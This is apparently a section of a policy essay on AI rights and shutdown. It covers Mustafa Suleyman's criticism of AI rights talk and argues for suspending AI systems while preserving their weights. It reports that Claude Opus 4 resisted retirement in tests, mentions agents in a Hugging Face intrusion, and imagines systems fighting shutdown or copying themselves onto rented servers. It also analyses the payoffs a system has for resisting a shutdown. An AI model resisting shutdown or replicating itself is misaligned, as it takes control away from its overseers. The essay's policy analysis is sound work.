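Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that talk of AI rights is dangerous. In a September 2026 essay, he accused Anthropic of training Claude to think it may be conscious. He wrote that controlling a system that believes it has rights "may well be impossible", according to CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*. He asked how much more dangerous the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion might have been if they had believed their rights were under attack. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reports that he also opposes legal personhood, which would let AI systems own assets and trade.

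Suleyman's argument weakens retirement interviews as evidence. If a developer trains a model on documents about its possible inner life, the model will probably describe one whether or not it has one.

Legal rights would also cause practical problems in an emergency. A lawyer acting for the system could ask a judge to pause a shutdown while the system was still attacking a hospital. A developer could use the system's supposed interests to protect its own revenue. A system that owned money could rent servers for more copies of itself, and courts or legislators would have to decide whether each copy had its own rights.

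Microsoft competes with Anthropic, which is a reason to read Suleyman's criticism with some care. The tests of Claude Opus 4 leave the dispute open, because Suleyman could attribute the model's resistance to its training, while Anthropic treats it as a reason to make retirement less final. Suleyman accepts that evidence could change his mind. In November he wrote that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until they could design it out, according to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026).

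### Why suspension suits both sides

Suleyman wants people to be able to stop any AI system. People who think such systems may have interests want to avoid an irreversible loss. Suspending a system immediately while preserving its weights satisfies both demands. The system gets no hearing or veto, but officials can restore it if they were wrong about the danger or its moral status.

Reversibility may also make a shutdown safer. In the scores above, a system gets 0 points for accepting a permanent shutdown and 1 for fighting it, so it does better by fighting. If it expects to run again, accepting the shutdown might be worth 2 points, and it no longer gains by fighting. This applies only to a system that plans ahead and believes the promise of a restart, so officials should not rely on it in place of a working off switch.

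Legislators can justify keeping the weights without mentioning the system's interests, because the need to preserve evidence, protect the owner's property and allow for official error is reason enough. A law based on those reasons would not imply that a model has rights. The smaller facial recognition models in the FTC cases present little conflict, since hardly anyone thinks they have interests, and the people in the photographs have a good claim to have the models destroyed.

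A person who believes that a system has a strong interest in running would still object to storing it forever, and a person worried about theft would still object to storing it at all. Regular reviews and offline, encrypted storage would partly answer both objections. The law would also need to name a custodian in case the developer went bankrupt. Otherwise a court might sell a suspended model to pay the developer's debts, and the buyer might want to switch it back on.
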